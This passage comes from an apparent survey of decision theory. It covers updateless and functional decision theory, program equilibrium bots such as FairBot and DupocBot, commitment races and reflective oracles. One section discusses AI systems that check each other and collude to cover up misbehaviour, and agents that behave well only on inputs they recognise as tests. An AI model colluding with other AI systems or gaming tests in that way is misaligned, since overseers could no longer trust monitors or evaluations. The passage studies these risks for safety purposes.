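This is positive when h is below 10/11. If all biases are equally likely, k heads in n demonstration flips make h equal to (k + 1)/(n + 2). After eight heads in eight flips, h is 0.9 and the agent pays. After nine in nine, h is exactly 10/11 and the agent is indifferent. After ten in ten, it refuses. So UDT 1.1 acts just as if it had updated on the demonstration.

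Now suppose Omega considers every demonstration the agent might have seen. On tails, it gives the agent $100 with a probability equal to the overall probability that the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying after a particular demonstration e costs $10 × P(e and heads) on average. It raises the chance of receiving the $100 on tails by P(e | heads), and the official flip lands tails half the time, so it earns $100 × 0.5 × P(e | heads) on average. Since heads also has a prior probability of one half, this equals $100 × P(e and heads), ten times the cost. The agent should therefore pay after any demonstration, even a hundred heads in a row.

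So UDT 1.1 updates on the demonstration when Omega's reasoning about the agent does, and not otherwise. Demski and colleagues generalise this by splitting the expected utility of a response φ into branches, one for each observation o:

E_p[u | φ] = Σ p(o | φ) · E_p[u | φ, o].

Suppose the response φ to one observation affects neither the probabilities of the branches nor the expected utility of the other branches. Then only that observation's term in the sum varies with φ, so the agent maximises the sum by maximising expected utility given what it has observed, as EDT would. Most everyday decisions are presumably like this. UDT departs from EDT when someone's treatment of the agent in one branch depends on what the agent does in another.

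### The Bomb

MacAskill's best-known objection to FDT applies to updateless agents too. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and taking it means burning slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left only if it predicted that the agent would take Right. The predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. It left a note saying that it predicted Right, and the agent can see the bomb.

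FDT recommends taking Left based on a calculation over policies. Let L be the loss in dollars from burning to death, and assume that the simulated agent also sees a bomb.

- A policy of taking Left on seeing a bomb leads the predictor to leave Left empty, except once in 10²⁴ cases, so its expected cost is L/10²⁴.
- A policy of taking Right on seeing a bomb costs almost exactly $100.

Left is the better policy unless L exceeds about $10²⁶. But the agent in front of the bomb is certain of what each box contains, and MacAskill argues that she therefore doesn't need probabilities. FDT violates his principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, which requires an agent who is certain of the state of the world and the payoffs to choose the act with the highest utility.

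Some readers asked why a decision theory couldn't recommend taking Left unless there is a bomb in it. The answer depends on what the simulated agent sees. If it sees a bomb, this policy makes it take Right, so the predictor plants the bomb and the real agent pays $100 nearly every time. If the simulated agent sees an empty Left box, it takes Left whatever its policy for bombs, so the real agent's response to a bomb has no effect on the prediction. A bomb then means that the predictor made a mistake, and an updateless agent takes Right, as other agents would.

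*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* replies to MacAskill's charge that FDT makes bizarre recommendations. Defenders of taking Left usually point out that agents with this policy save $100 in all but one case in 10²⁴, and that MacAskill describes only the exception. One of them compares the objection to recommending a lottery ticket because that particular ticket will win. The comparison isn't quite fair, because this agent can see the bomb, while a lottery player doesn't know which ticket will win.

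Others point out that anyone who seemed to be in this situation should doubt the description of it, because a false note or a faulty memory would be far more likely than a one-in-a-trillion-trillion error. This is good practical advice, but it changes the example instead of answering the question it raises.

The two views of what a decision theory is for lead to different answers in the Bomb case as stated. A designer who trusts the prior and the error rate has good reason to build an agent that takes Left, but someone advising an agent already facing the bomb would tell it to take Right. It is hard to see what further fact could show that either answer is wrong.

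### Which facts should the prior leave open?

UDT depends on its prior much more than ordinary theories do, because the agent never updates it. Deciding what the prior should contain is especially awkward for mathematical facts. Suppose Omega replaces the coin with the trillionth digit of π and treats an odd digit as heads. If the prior gives an odd digit a probability of one half, paying is worth $45, as before. If the prior already includes the fact that the digit is odd, paying is worth −$10. The threshold is again 10/11, so two agents that apply the same formula with different priors may do opposite things.

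An ideal Bayesian prior includes every mathematical truth, so an agent that uses it never pays when asked. An agent whose prior leaves every calculation open may pay when it shouldn't, because that prior can be wrong about simple arithmetic. Few people would want an agent to pay to benefit a world where the first decimal digit of π isn't 1. Demski and colleagues say that the early beliefs of an agent with limited computing power can be almost anything, which makes them a poor basis for permanent commitments.

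Abram Demski raises a similar doubt about ordinary coins in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024). Omega asks for $100 after tails and would have given $10,000 after heads. It returns every week with the same offer, based on the same flip. The prior still gives heads a probability of one half, so each payment looks worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a UDT agent pays every week forever. After a hundred weeks it has handed over $10,000 to benefit a world it has long known isn't real. Many people who would pay once will hesitate by then, although the arithmetic is the same.

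Demski's other example concerns worlds the agent will never visit. Suppose the prior gives a 50 percent chance of ending up in Lizard World, where lizards reward any agent whose policy is to update in the ordinary way. The agent finds itself on Earth and faces the $10 and $100 mugging. A policy of refusing gives up $45 on average on Earth but earns the lizards' reward in Lizard World, so the agent refuses whenever the reward exceeds $45. Making Lizard World less likely doesn't remove the problem, since at a prior probability of one in a million, a reward of about $45 million has the same effect.

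An agent needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world it is in, and a broad prior will contain many worlds that could affect whether paying in counterfactual mugging is the best policy. The usual claim that updateless decision theory (UDT) pays therefore assumes that these other worlds don't make refusing the better policy. Demski calls this quite a large assumption.

Demski also considers a designer who knows exactly what people value but is unsure which of two priors represents their beliefs. If acting on the wrong prior, or on an even mixture of the two, would be catastrophic by human standards, the designer would want the AI to find out which is right and then use it, which requires updating. An imaginary critic in the essay replies that an agent has no choice but to trust its own prior. Demski answers that people don't fully know what their prior is and are still working out which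 one they would endorse.

### Updating on some facts and not others

These examples suggest a compromise in which the agent updates on some information and stays updateless about the rest. Demski's simplest proposal, *eventual learning*, applies UDT to a prior that lags behind the agent's evidence. The agent eventually updates on every fact, so it may pay Omega for a while but later stops paying for the same coin flip. However, any updating gives the agent some reason to commit to its later choices beforehand. Demski doesn't insist that rationality requires eventual learning.

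Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and a co-author proposed another compromise in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023). Their agent never updates its prior in the usual way, but it revises the prior when it thinks of a possibility it had overlooked. It then follows the policy it now thinks it should have chosen at the start.

Their example is a game of Chicken, in which each driver can swerve or drive straight, and a crash is the worst outcome for both. Alice's opponent moves first and can predict her policy. If her policy is to drive straight whatever the opponent does, the opponent swerves. But when an opponent drives straight at her, it occurs to Alice that some opponents may be crazy and never swerve. If she now thinks she should have given this possibility enough weight from the start, she swerves. A sane opponent can foresee this and drive straight at her to make her think of this possibility.

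Alice could avoid this exploitation by ignoring the new idea, but then she would crash into opponents who really are crazy. Macé and colleagues show that in some problems no policy is both best by the revised prior and safe from such exploitation. They prefer the policy that is best by the revised prior, and accept that others may sometimes exploit it.

Martín Soto argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that this trade-off is fundamental. An agent that lets its actions depend on a piece of information can respond better to its circumstances, but others may be able to exploit that dependence. Ignoring the information makes the agent harder to manipulate but may commit it to a serious mistake. The agent can't avoid this trade-off by learning everything first and then deciding what to use, because that decision would depend on what it had learned. There are many possible compromises,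 since an agent could ignore any subset of the facts it might learn, and even three facts have eight subsets.

Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because it can learn anything and then respond as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed but said the problem remains, because the earlier self still has to decide which actions should depend on which information, and agents with different priors will decide differently. They may then fail to coordinate, or rush to commit before the others do. Yudkowsky expects highly intelligent agents to avoid such failures, but Soto has found no convincing argument that they will.

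One reader of Soto's essay suggested that an agent update on all calculations but not on observations. Such an agent would pay Omega when the outcome depends on a coin flip, but refuse when it depends on a digit of π that the agent has already calculated. The advantage is that thinking clearly never hurts the agent. Soto doubts that mathematical and empirical information can be sharply separated, and points out that other agents might still gain by committing before they calculate.

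Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) treats the hypotheses in the prior as parties to a bargain. In its example, an AI thinks it equally likely that people value rainbows and that they value puppies, and it will soon find out which. Filling a universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Finding out and acting accordingly is worth 95 on average, while always making rainbows is worth 50, so under UDT the AI learns what people value.

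The result changes if the utility function under each hypothesis gives equal weight to what the AI does in that hypothesis's world and what it would do in the other. Always making rainbows is then worth 0.5 × 200 = 100, while acting on what the AI learns is still worth 95. An AI using UDT therefore makes rainbows even after learning that people value puppies.

In Demski's scheme, the AI's fallback is to do what an agent that updates would do. It departs from this only for a policy that is better under each hypothesis, and it picks the one that maximises the product of the gains. In the second version of the example, no policy is better under both hypotheses, so the AI keeps the fallback and gives people what they value. A reader objected that if it makes no difference under either hypothesis which world the AI is in, making rainbows is the right answer. Demski replied that the even odds may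 represent uncertainty about what people truly value, in which case a guarantee that the true values will be served is better than a higher average.

Demski admits that the scheme has a defect. If the prior contains two exactly opposed hypotheses, they can never both gain, so no trade can have a higher product than the fallback, however much the other hypotheses would benefit. Machine learning commonly produces sets of hypotheses like this. *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a summary that Demski edited in May 2026, describes this line of work as still seeking to combine the advantages of updating and not updating.

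### Wei Dai's list of open problems

In 2023 Dai wrote that UDT had perhaps shown decision theory to be more puzzling than anyone had realised, and was no longer sure that it was on the right track. Dai listed seven problems:

1. People seem to have *indexical* values, such as caring about themselves in particular and not about every copy of themselves. UDT assumes that the agent's values are fixed over whole worlds and don't change with what it learns about its place in them.
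2. It is unclear how to make an agent updateless about mathematical facts, or how to stop agents from racing to commit themselves before they have thought.
3. UDT treats rival views about how to reason from one's own existence as differences in preference, but doesn't explain where these preferences come from.
4. A few CDT agents can do better than the UDT agents around them.
5. Game theory is more confusing for UDT agents than for CDT agents.
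6. UDT assumes that the agent knows its own source code, which people do not.
7. Nobody has a satisfactory definition of logical counterfactuals, or of the conditional probabilities that might replace them.

A simple calculation illustrates the fourth problem. Suppose that 90 percent of a population follows UDT and 10 percent follows CDT, and that random pairs play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the $1,000,000 and $1,000 payoffs. Nobody can tell who follows which theory. The UDT agents all cooperate, because that earns them an average of $900,000, whereas they would get $1,000 each if they all defected. The CDT agents defect and average 0.9 × $1,001,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $901,000. A CDT agent in this population therefore has no reason to wish it followed UDT.

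One reply is that any small group could do the same to a larger one. If 1 percent of UDT agents were in red rooms and the rest in blue rooms, those in the red rooms might reason that they could safely defect. But a few UDT agents among many CDT agents gain nothing, so the advantage isn't symmetrical. The example undermines the claim that every agent would do better by adopting UDT, but it doesn't show that UDT chooses badly by its own standards.

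None of the seven problems has a generally accepted solution. Vanessa Kosoy replied to Dai that they all reduce to two unfinished parts of Kosoy's theory of learning agents, but Dai still considered most of them unsolved. To address the second problem, Soto and Demski have built a version of UDT for agents that are uncertain about mathematics, but Demski and colleagues describe it as not very good. The sixth problem matters less for a program that can read its own code, but the program still has to work out which other computations its choice is correlated with. For the seventh problem, recent versions of FDT are meant to avoid logical counterfactuals rather than define them.

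## Agents that read each other's source code

One problem on Dai's list was that game theory is more confusing for UDT agents than for CDT agents. In Newcomb's problem, only the predictor reads code. When two agents read each other's code, each is the other's predictor, so neither can simply predict the other and then choose.

Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, give an example with two charitable funds. An open-source AI runs each fund and has $10,000 left to give. Both funds value a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units. Fund 1 values a dollar spent on cleaning the streets of Town 1 at 3 units, and Fund 2 values the streets of Town 2 in the same way. If neither cares about the other's streets, each fund faces these payoffs, in thousands of units:

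| | Other fund gives to climate | Other fund cleans its streets |
|---|---|---|
| Give to climate | 40 | 20 |
| Clean own streets | 50 | 30 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which giving to climate counts as cooperation. If both funds clean their own streets, each gets 30 instead of the 40 it would get if both gave to climate.

### Program equilibrium and CliqueBot

In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz proposed analysing such cases as a game between the designers. Each designer submits a program, which receives the other program's source code as input and returns an action. Write U₁(p, q) for the first designer's payoff when the programs are p and q. A pair (p*, q*) is a *program equilibrium* if

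U₁(p*, q*) ≥ U₁(p, q*) for every program p,

and the same holds for the second designer. In other words, neither designer can gain by submitting a different program. The definition assumes that every program halts and returns an action.

The simplest cooperative program, usually called CliqueBot, cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. It uses quining to access its own code. If both designers submit CliqueBot, each gets 40. If one designer submits a different program, the other's CliqueBot defects, and the designer who switched gets at most 30. So two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium, although mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of the original game.

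CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that adding a single comment to one copy makes both defect. The two funds would probably fail this test, since each AI may contain code specific to its own causes. A designer could add a list of approved programs, but Barasz, Christiano and colleagues object in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) that the designer would then be doing all the relevant reasoning outside the program. A program could instead run its opponent's code to see what it does, but if both programs do this, each waits for the other forever.

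### FairBot

Barasz and colleagues design agents that search for a proof instead of comparing code. Their FairBot cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and defects otherwise. If PA proves only true statements, FairBot is *unexploitable*, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

Vladimir Slepnev first proved that two FairBots cooperate when they meet. This outcome is not obvious, because each program's action depends on the other's, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first". As before, □A means that PA proves A.

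1. The second FairBot cooperates if PA proves A, and the first cooperates if PA proves B. PA can verify this from their code, so it proves □A → B and □B → A.
2. PA therefore proves (□A and □B) → (A and B).
3. A proof of "A and B" contains what is needed to prove each part, so PA proves □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
4. Combining the last two lines, PA proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B". Each FairBot finds the proof it is looking for, and both cooperate.

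The argument doesn't require the two programs to be the same. They can be written in different programming languages and even search for proofs in different formal systems, as long as both systems can prove everything in a common core strong enough for the argument.

### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, although it could defect against CooperateBot at no risk. Barasz and colleagues count this as a fault. They describe a person with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect others. The virus could mutate and put the person in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus cooperates by not mutating, but nobody thinks the person should spread the virus in return.

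Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it finds two proofs:

```
PrudentBot(opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent cooperates with PrudentBot"
       and PA+1 proves "opponent defects against DefectBot":
              return cooperate
    otherwise: return defect
```

DefectBot always defects, and PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it.

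FairBot passes the second test only because the test uses the stronger system, PA+1. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA can prove that DefectBot defects, but it can't rule out that PA also proves the opposite, since that would amount to proving its own consistency. PA+1 can rule this out. Since FairBot passes the second test, PrudentBot and FairBot each cooperate exactly when PA proves that the other does, so the FairBot argument applies again. PrudentBot cooperates with its own copies for the same reason.

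Something like the second test is necessary. Suppose a program bases its choice only on what PA can prove about how the opponent treats it. If the program provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates back, and so does CooperateBot. The program can't distinguish the two, so it cooperates with both.

No program does best against every opponent, because someone can always write an opponent that cooperates with everything except that program, much like the unfair problems discussed earlier. The difficulty remains even among programs that reason only about behaviour. Barasz and colleagues describe a TrollBot that cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against PrudentBot, which defects against DefectBot. They doubt that anyone would meet a TrollBot in practice, but they haven't found a formal way to exclude such opponents.

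### Programs with a limited proof search

FairBot may have to search forever, so a runnable version needs a limit. DupocBot (short for "defect unless proof of cooperation") is FairBot restricted to proofs of at most k symbols. Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that two DupocBots cooperate once k is large enough. They can do so even though neither can trace the other's k-symbol search step by step in fewer than k symbols, because a proof can reason about the code without tracing the search. It is still unclear how large k must be, and Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, lists finding an explicit bound as an open problem.

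CupodBot reverses DupocBot's rule. It cooperates unless it finds a proof, again of at most k symbols, that the opponent defects against it. When k is large, two CupodBots prove that they will both defect, and so they do, even though each cooperates by default. The outcome between DupocBot and CupodBot was an open problem until *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settled it for a specific proof system.

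Their system is Peano arithmetic with one extra constant for each action. An axiom states that one constant equals 0 and the other equals 1, but leaves open which is which. Swapping the two constants throughout a valid proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length. The rest of the argument is short:

1. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot's code gives CupodBot.
2. DupocBot looks for a proof that CupodBot cooperates with it. CupodBot looks for a proof that DupocBot defects against it. Each statement is the other with the actions swapped, so either both searches succeed or both fail.
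3. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect. This can't happen, because DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.
4. Both searches therefore fail. DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever k is.

Duclaux and colleagues also correct an earlier claim about a one-line program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell had stated that it cooperates with CooperateBot, but for large enough k it defects against everyone. If the program could prove that it defects, it could also prove the statement, because the "if" part would be false, and so it would defect. Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists. The same kind of self-fulfilling proof arises in the five-and-ten problem.

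Such mistakes are a good reason to have a computer check the proofs. Duclaux and colleagues wrote their framework in the proof assistant Lean, which accepts a theorem only if every step of its proof is valid. The framework contains about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. AI agents wrote most of it in about two months, while the researchers designed the definitions and main statements.

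For a set of 12 programs, the Lean library settles 69 of the 78 possible pairings. The other nine remain unsettled because of the difficulty of proving that a search has failed. If an opponent cooperates with DupocBot only because the opponent's own k-symbol search has failed, DupocBot needs a proof of that failure no longer than k symbols to cooperate in return. Whether such a short proof exists is tied to an open question in logic about how long a proof must be to show that a system has no contradiction of length n or less. For the same reason, nobody knows whether PrudentBot cooperates with its own copy if it uses the limit k for both of its searches.

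### Seeing only part of the other agent

All these programs read the opponent's complete code. In practice, an agent may only be able to query another system, or may know only which company made it. Duclaux and colleagues model this uncertainty by giving each program a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might be. They are mainly worried about collusion. Some safety methods have AI systems check one another, and "cooperation" between those systems could mean covering up each other's misbehaviour.

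Transparency provably makes no difference if both players have *undetectable deviations*. A player has these if it can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes whichever action the player prefers. The opponent's response then can't depend on what the player does, so the only stable outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection, as it is without transparency. An agent that behaves well only on inputs it recognises as tests has undetectable deviations if its opponent sees only how it behaves on those tests.

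Their experiments use eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot, CooperateBot, DefectBot and several that simulate the opponent against a fixed program. Mutual cooperation pays each player 2 and mutual defection pays 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other loses 1. The researchers vary two quantities:

- *Transparency*, from 0 to 1, is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the available information removes.
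- *Caution*, also from 0 to 1, is the probability that a program must give to opponents it would cooperate with before it cooperates.

The information makes programs similar to the true opponent seem more likely. One version measures similarity by how the programs behave and the other by how much of their code differs. For each combination, the researchers compute the equilibria and simulate populations in which the more successful programs spread. This table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation is an equilibrium:

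| Caution | Similar behaviour | Similar code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The shift to cooperation is abrupt. With behavioural information and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reaches it. Below this threshold, populations end in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of transparency where they cycle without settling.

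These numbers depend on which eight programs are in the set and on the assumption that the short proofs of failed searches don't exist. If they do exist, high transparency still leads to cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold. The direction of the effect seems more trustworthy than the exact numbers, and it gives designers who fear collusion a reason to limit what AI systems can learn about one another.

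### Cooperation without proofs

Simulation can work if the programs have a way to stop. Caspar Oesterheld's ϵGroundedFairBot cooperates with a small probability ϵ, say 1 percent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two of them meet, each level of simulation has a 1 percent chance of being the last, so the process ends after about 100 levels on average. The last program cooperates, and every program above it copies that move.

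To see that this is an equilibrium for the two funds, suppose Fund 1 switches to a program that cooperates with probability q. Fund 2's ϵGroundedFairBot then cooperates with probability 0.01 + 0.99q. Fund 1's expected payoff, in thousands, is

30 + 20(0.01 + 0.99q) − 10q = 30.2 + 9.8q,

which is highest when q is 1. Fund 1 can't do better than 40, which it already had. The method needs no theorem about provability, and Levine reports that its supporters consider it more robust than the proof-based approach. Its protection is slightly weaker, since DefectBot can exploit it 1 percent of the time. Like FairBot, it also cooperates with CooperateBot.

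Most modern AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from millions of numerical parameters and not from readable rules. One response is to have language models write and interpret readable programs, as Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) do in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*. Another is to let behaviour depend directly on both players' parameters. In *Parametric Open Source Games*, Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026) have each player i choose a number θᵢ, and player i then cooperates with probability

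σ(θᵢ + γθⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here θⱼ is the other player's number, and the coupling γ measures how strongly each player's behaviour responds to it. At γ = 0 the players ignore each other.

Each player adjusts its own number, θᵢ, in small steps in whatever direction raises its own payoff. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose both start out cooperating half the time. A small increase in a player's own probability of cooperating lowers its payoff by 1.5 per unit of probability, the average of 5 − 3 and 1 − 0. The same increase in the other player's probability raises its payoff by 3.5 per unit, the average of 3 − 0 and 5 − 1. Raising θᵢ changes the other player's probability γ times as much as the player's own, so it increases the player's payoff when 3.5γ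 exceeds 1.5, which means γ must exceed 3/7. In simulations, the switch from defection to cooperation occurs close to this value.

This result concerns only the direction in which learning begins. Both players choosing the largest allowed number is an equilibrium at γ = 1.5 but not at γ = 0.7, even though 0.7 is above the threshold, because at 0.7 either player could gain about 1 by choosing a smaller number. Todorov and colleagues also let the players learn the coupling itself. The players reached cooperation when they started with a strong coupling, but not reliably when they started with none. So selfish learning can sustain cooperation in this model once behaviour is strongly coupled, but often fails to produce the coupling.

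### Too many equilibria

Program equilibrium allows cooperation but doesn't guarantee it. Two DefectBots are also in equilibrium, since no program can gain by cooperating with DefectBot. More generally, every equilibrium without randomisation in the original game is also an equilibrium when players submit programs.

Tennenholtz also proved a *folk theorem*, which *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* summarises. A program equilibrium can give the players any achievable payoffs, as long as each player gets more than the others could limit it to. For instance, Fund 1 could submit a program that cleans its streets 40 percent of the time and otherwise gives to climate, while Fund 2's program always gives to climate. Each program defects if the other fund submits anything else. Fund 1 averages 44 and Fund 2 averages 32. Fund 2 has no reason to switch programs, which would leave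 it with at most 30.

Designers who choose separately may therefore choose programs that don't cooperate with each other. If one submits CliqueBot and the other DupocBot, both programs defect, although each would cooperate with a copy of itself. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes several more programs that cooperate with copies of themselves, including one that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. Conitzer and Oesterheld warn that each player may aim for an equilibrium slightly better for itself, and that the resulting combination may be neither an equilibrium nor a good outcome. They also say that standard learning algorithms tend to produce mutual defection in program games.

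Duclaux and colleagues got more encouraging results from simulated populations. With full transparency and the same eight programs, all 1,000 random starting populations reached full cooperation, although mutual defection was also an equilibrium. When two programs that cooperate with everyone except one named opponent were added, 97.5 percent of populations reached full cooperation. But players in a Prisoner's Dilemma at least agree that mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection. In games where players disagree about which good outcome to aim for, programs like FairBot and PrudentBot create a bargaining problem, and Barasz and colleagues say their results don't show how to resolve it.

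### When predicting the predictor costs money

An agent does not always do better when it can reason more powerfully than those around it. One example is a variant of Newcomb's problem known as *agent simulates predictor*. The predictor has limited computing power. It searches for a proof of at most N symbols that the agent will take one box, and fills the opaque box only if it finds such a proof. The agent is powerful enough to run the predictor's whole search before choosing. It then takes whichever option it can prove pays more.

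1. Suppose the predictor finds a proof that the agent takes one box. The opaque box is then full. The agent runs the same search, learns this, and proves that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000. It takes both, so the predictor has proved something false. This is impossible if its formal system is sound.
2. So the predictor finds no proof, and the opaque box is empty. The agent learns this too, takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

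A one-line program that always takes one box would get $1,000,000, because the predictor could easily prove what it does. The powerful agent gets $999,000 less because it works out a fact that it would have been better off ignoring. The predictor would also fill the box for a clever agent if there were a short proof that the agent takes one box, so it is not simply biased against clever agents.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* studies two formal versions of Newcomb's problem, based on a model of Slepnev's, in which one side has more computing power and the other has stronger axioms. A proof-based UDT agent takes one box in one version and both boxes in the other.

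An agent could avoid the loss by settling its policy before it runs the predictor. If its code makes it take one box whatever the simulation shows, there may be a short proof that it takes one box. But the agent then has to decide in advance which calculations shouldn't affect its choice. Updateless agents have the same difficulty with the digits of π.

### Commitment races

In Slepnev's number game, players each write down a number and receive that amount only if the total is 10 or less. The human wrote 9, and the agent, having predicted this, could get no more than 1. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* connects this game with the Newcomb variant. In both, the agent does worse because it responds to its prediction.

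Now suppose that both players are programs. A designer can submit a program that writes 9 without looking at the opponent, or one that reads the opponent and makes the best reply. Assume that two programs of the second kind manage to settle on 5 each. The payoffs are:

| | Other commits to 9 | Other responds |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to 9 | $0 | $9 |
| Respond | $1 | $5 |

Each designer wants to commit if the other responds and to respond if the other commits. If they can't coordinate, the only symmetric equilibrium is for each to commit with probability 0.8. Then 64 percent of the time both commit and get nothing, and each averages $1.80 when they could have had $5.

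This becomes a *commitment race* when agents can choose when to commit. An agent that learns its opponent has already committed to demanding $9 can do no better than accept $1, so it would have preferred to commit before finding out. Its opponent can reason the same way, so both have an incentive to commit earlier, when they have thought less and know less about each other and so are more likely to make incompatible commitments. For programs, the order of reasoning matters more than clock time, so a program that never examines its opponent has in effect committed first, even if it runs last.

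Programs that read code can weaken this incentive. A program could write 5 if it can tell that the opponent writes 5 or less, and write 10 otherwise. Against this program, an opponent that writes 9 gets nothing and one that writes 5 gets $5, so the aggressive commitment no longer pays. However, the program is itself a commitment, and if the opponent insists on 6 in the same way because the opponent's designer has a different idea of a fair split, both get nothing.

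Levine describes another approach by Oesterheld and Conitzer, called *safe Pareto improvements*. The people whom the agents represent change the agents' available actions and incentives so that none of these people ends up worse off than if the agents had played the original game. They can do this without predicting how the agents will play. This could make a failed negotiation less harmful, but the agents would still have to settle who gets what.

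### Who chooses the program?

Payoffs do not appear in the code of FairBot or DupocBot. If someone changed the game so that mutual cooperation was the worst outcome for both players, two FairBots would still cooperate. Only the designers look at the payoffs and conclude that FairBot is a good program to submit. Conitzer and Oesterheld accept that this approach may suit people who are designing AI systems, but point out that it avoids the question of how the agent itself should learn or reason. They would like a system that could work out for itself that a program such as ϵGroundedFairBot is a good choice.

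Finding fixed programs that cooperate therefore does not yet give agents a general rule for choosing which program to be. Such a rule would have to start from the payoffs and the opponent's code, and work even when the opponent is using a rule of its own. Barasz and colleagues answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether their results imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

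## Agents that predict their own actions with probabilities

If agents choose for themselves how to treat one another, each has to predict what others will do while they are predicting it. One approach is to build a learning agent that assigns probabilities to its own future actions as well as to whatever it may encounter, including agents like itself. Consistent predictions provably exist, although no computer could calculate them exactly.

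### A predictor that contains itself

Suppose that programs can consult a perfect predictor of programs. A programmer can then use quining to write a program that asks about itself and does the opposite:

```
contrarian():
    ask: "is the probability that contrarian() returns 1
          greater than 1/2?"
    if the answer is yes: return 0
    otherwise:            return 1
```

If the predictor always answers yes, the program always returns 0, and if it always answers no, the program always returns 1, so the predictor is wrong either way. This is a *diagonal* contradiction, the same kind used to prove that no program can determine whether any given program halts.

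The traditional solution is a hierarchy of oracles, in which a halting oracle answers questions about ordinary programs, a stronger oracle answers questions about programs that consult the first, and so on. This doesn't help two equally powerful agents that predict each other, because each would have to be a level above the other.

In 2015, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues proposed a *reflective oracle*, which answers questions about programs that consult the same oracle. Each query specifies a program, an input and a threshold p. The oracle must answer yes if the program returns 1 on that input with probability above p, and no if the probability is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

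Let t be the probability that the oracle answers yes to the contrarian program, which then returns 1 with probability 1 − t.

1. If 1 − t were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer yes every time. Then t would be 1 and 1 − t would be 0, a contradiction.
2. If 1 − t were below 1/2, the oracle would have to answer no every time. Then t would be 0 and 1 − t would be 1, also a contradiction.
3. So 1 − t is exactly 1/2, and the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin.

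The coin doesn't have to be fair. If the program asks about a threshold of 0.7 instead, then by the same argument the oracle must answer yes 30 percent of the time, and the program returns 1 with probability 0.7.

A program can find any probability to any desired precision by querying the oracle about thresholds and halving the remaining range with each query. If a program might run forever without returning anything, the oracle can split the probability of that happening between 0 and 1 in any proportion.

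Fallenstein and colleagues proved that reflective oracles exist. Some are *limit computable*, meaning a program can produce guesses that converge on the oracle's behaviour, though nobody can tell how close the current guess is.

### Reflective AIXI and the grain of truth

AIXI, Hutter's idealised learning agent, considers roughly every environment that a program could simulate. It gives simpler environments more weight, updates the weights by Bayes' rule and plans the best course of action. No program can compute what AIXI does, so AIXI doesn't consider environments that contain a second AIXI, and it may never learn to predict them.

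Game theorists had already met this difficulty. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players in a repeated game end up close to a Nash equilibrium if their beliefs have a *grain of truth*, meaning that each player's hypotheses include the way the others actually play. This condition is hard to satisfy because player 1's best policy may be missing from player 2's hypotheses. Adding it changes player 2's beliefs and therefore player 2's best policy, which may now be missing from player 1's hypotheses, and so on. The players need a set of hypotheses that already contains the best policies for players who hold beliefs over that same set.

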